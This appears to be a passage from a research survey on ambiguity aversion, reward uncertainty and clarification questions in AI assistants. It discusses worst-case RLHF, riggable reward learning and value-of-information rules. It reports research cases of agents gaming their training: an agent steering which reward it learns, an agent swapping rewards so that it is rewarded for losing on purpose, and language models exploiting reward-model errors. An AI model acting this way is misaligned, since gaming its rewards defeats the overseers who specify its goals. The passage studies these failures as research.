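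More feedback may not correct an agent that starts with a wrong assumption. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* describes an agent that assumes a coin has a fixed bias, when it actually lands heads once, then tails twice, then heads four times, and so on. By the end of each long run, the agent gives a probability of about two thirds to the side that will not appear in the next run. An assistant that assumed a fixed rate of approval could misjudge a person with changing moods in the same way. A set of priors that allowed the rate to change would prevent this false confidence.

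If designers discover that an assistant's set of reward functions omits the right one, they have to add it and work out a new plan. For an infra-Bayesian assistant, they must also recalculate the stored value of branches that did not occur. An overseer should therefore be able to correct the set and the plan, as well as answer the assistant's questions.

### Deferring to a mentor

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes a worst-case agent that asks a mentor for help. The agent is unsure how its environment works, but it receives rewards directly, so it doesn't learn values from the mentor. At each step, it selects world models, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability reaches a threshold β, such as 95 percent. It then finds the policy whose worst case across those models is best. It can either follow that policy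 or let the mentor choose the next action.

To estimate the value of the mentor's help, the agent draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random from its current beliefs and calculates how well the mentor would do, rather than assuming the worst case. It defers to the mentor if this estimate exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if its own worst-case value is zero. Pessimism therefore makes the agent more likely to defer, because it lowers the value of acting alone without lowering the estimated value of help. Pessimism has the opposite effect in the folder example, where the assistant uses the worst case to judge its choices after the answer.

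Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the chance that it defers to the mentor falls to zero. They also prove that, if β is close enough to 1, the agent will probably never be the first to cause an event that its models can represent. For any such event, one of its models matches the real world until the event happens and gives no reward from then on. If the event has never happened, the agent can't rule this model out, so it avoids the event or defers.

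These results assume that the true environment is among the agent's models, and the calculation is intractable in general. They also don't show that the agent keeps to its plans, since it selects a new set of models at each step. Still, using separate rules for deciding whether to ask and how to act may be a practical way to avoid information aversion.

### Learning processes that an agent can steer

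An agent with a single prior may also refuse to learn what it should value if its actions influence what it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who will adopt whatever career a parent recommends. Becoming a banker gives a reward of 10 under the banker reward function, and becoming a doctor gives 1 under the doctor reward function. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can determine its own values by choosing which parent to ask.

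Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process unriggable if the agent's policy can't change the reward function it will learn on average. An unriggable process can still be manipulated. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if it wins with that colour. Before the toss, the agent can swap the rewards without changing the side it will play, so that it is rewarded for losing. Each reward function still has probability 1/2, so the process is unriggable, but the agent makes the swap because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

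They therefore define a stronger condition. A learning process is uninfluenceable if the right reward function depends only on the environment, and the agent's observations merely provide evidence about that function. Learning is then like ordinary Bayesian updating, so an agent with a single prior has no reason to refuse free evidence.

The question about the folder meets this condition because the assistant cannot change what the person wants by asking. The worst-case assistant still avoids asking it. Making a learning process uninfluenceable removes the incentive to steer it, but an ambiguity-averse agent may still avoid learning.

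### Training against the worst reward model

Developers already use worst-case reasoning to train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare responses, developers fit a reward model to those comparisons, and the language model learns to produce responses that score highly. With too much training, the language model can exploit errors in the reward model, so that scores rise while the responses get worse. One remedy is to train several reward models and give each response the lowest score that any of them assigns. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) uses a rule of this kind.

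Taking the minimum over reward models separately for each response means that different responses can be scored by different models. Suppose one reward model scores two responses 1 and 0, and another scores them 0 and 1. A language model that picks each response with equal probability has an expected score of 1/2 under both reward models, but scoring each response by its minimum makes every policy worth 0. Rectangularity has the same effect on a machine with two levers when it allows both levers to be bad at once.

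Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that several such rules are special cases or approximations of one formula. If r is the uncertain reward for a response, they replace it with

$$\tilde r=-\beta\,\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big].$$

The formula gives close to the average reward when β is very large and close to the worst case when β is very small. When r is normally distributed, the formula subtracts σ²/(2β) from the average, where σ² is the variance of r. Hahami and colleagues note that optimizing for the worst case can give worse results than optimizing for the average if there are too few reward models or they share the same errors.

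The formula has the same form as multiplier preferences, which behave like expected utility with a more cautious utility function. An assistant that used it to evaluate whole plans, using a single distribution updated by Bayes' rule, would therefore follow through on its plans and never give anything up to avoid a free answer. It would be cautious without the failures described above, but it could not treat ambiguity differently from ordinary risk.

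Liu and colleagues train an agent to perform well in the worst case over a set of reward functions. The set contains every reward function that has a given correlation with an imperfect one in the situations a reference policy visits. Their method had better worst-case results than an earlier one in five environments, including traffic control and glucose monitoring. Its guarantee holds only if the true reward function is in the set.

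Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that maximising worst-case value could be too pessimistic. They trained a language model with 0.5 billion parameters and measured its improvement with a separate reward model. The best score was 0.79 when they maximised worst-case value, 1.20 when they used a standard method that didn't account for reward uncertainty, and 1.43 when they minimised worst-case regret relative to the best policy under the same reward function.

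Minimising regret would also keep the assistant to its plan in the folder example. After either answer, deleting risks a regret of 0.3 and archiving risks 0.5, so the assistant would still delete. But minimising regret doesn't always prevent a change of plan. In the train example, both plans have a maximum regret of 1/12 in advance. After learning that speed doesn't matter most, the assistant risks a regret of 1/9 with the cheap train and 1/7 with the comfortable one. A tiny bonus for the comfortable train would therefore make it plan to book that train and then switch to the cheap one.

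### Deciding when to ask

Recent assistants decide whether to ask by estimating what an answer is worth. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, give the assistant one belief b over what the user might want. Let V(b) be the expected utility of its best action under b, and let b_y be its belief after answer y. It asks a question that costs c only if

$$\sum_y p(y)\,V(b_y)-V(b)-c\;>\;0.$$

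They tested this on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight recommendations and online shopping. It matched or beat the best manually tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) starts from the same idea but trains assistants to ask questions instead of calculating the value of each one as it arises.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) also lets users correct the assistant after it acts. On a household planning task with simulated users, the assistant satisfied 56 to 59 percent of preferences, compared with 44 percent for one trained to ask questions, and asked about a fifth as many questions. When corrections took little effort, its reasoning often favored acting first. Ordinary reasoning models asked fewer questions as their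 reasoning effort increased, but the experiment doesn't link this to ambiguity aversion.

Good's theorem implies that the first two terms of Dong and colleagues' formula add up to at least zero when the assistant has a single belief and calculates exactly. If a designer replaced the belief with a set of priors and V with the worst case, the folder question would be worth 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 before any cost. The assistant would therefore stop asking about the kind of answer it understood least.

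None of the experiments in this section tests for information aversion or dynamic inconsistency. The reward-model experiments use a policy trained in advance that cannot ask the user questions, while the assistants that do ask have a single belief. A direct test would give one of these assistants a range of possible meanings for the user's answers, then compare how often it asks questions and how often it keeps to its announced plans under each updating rule.
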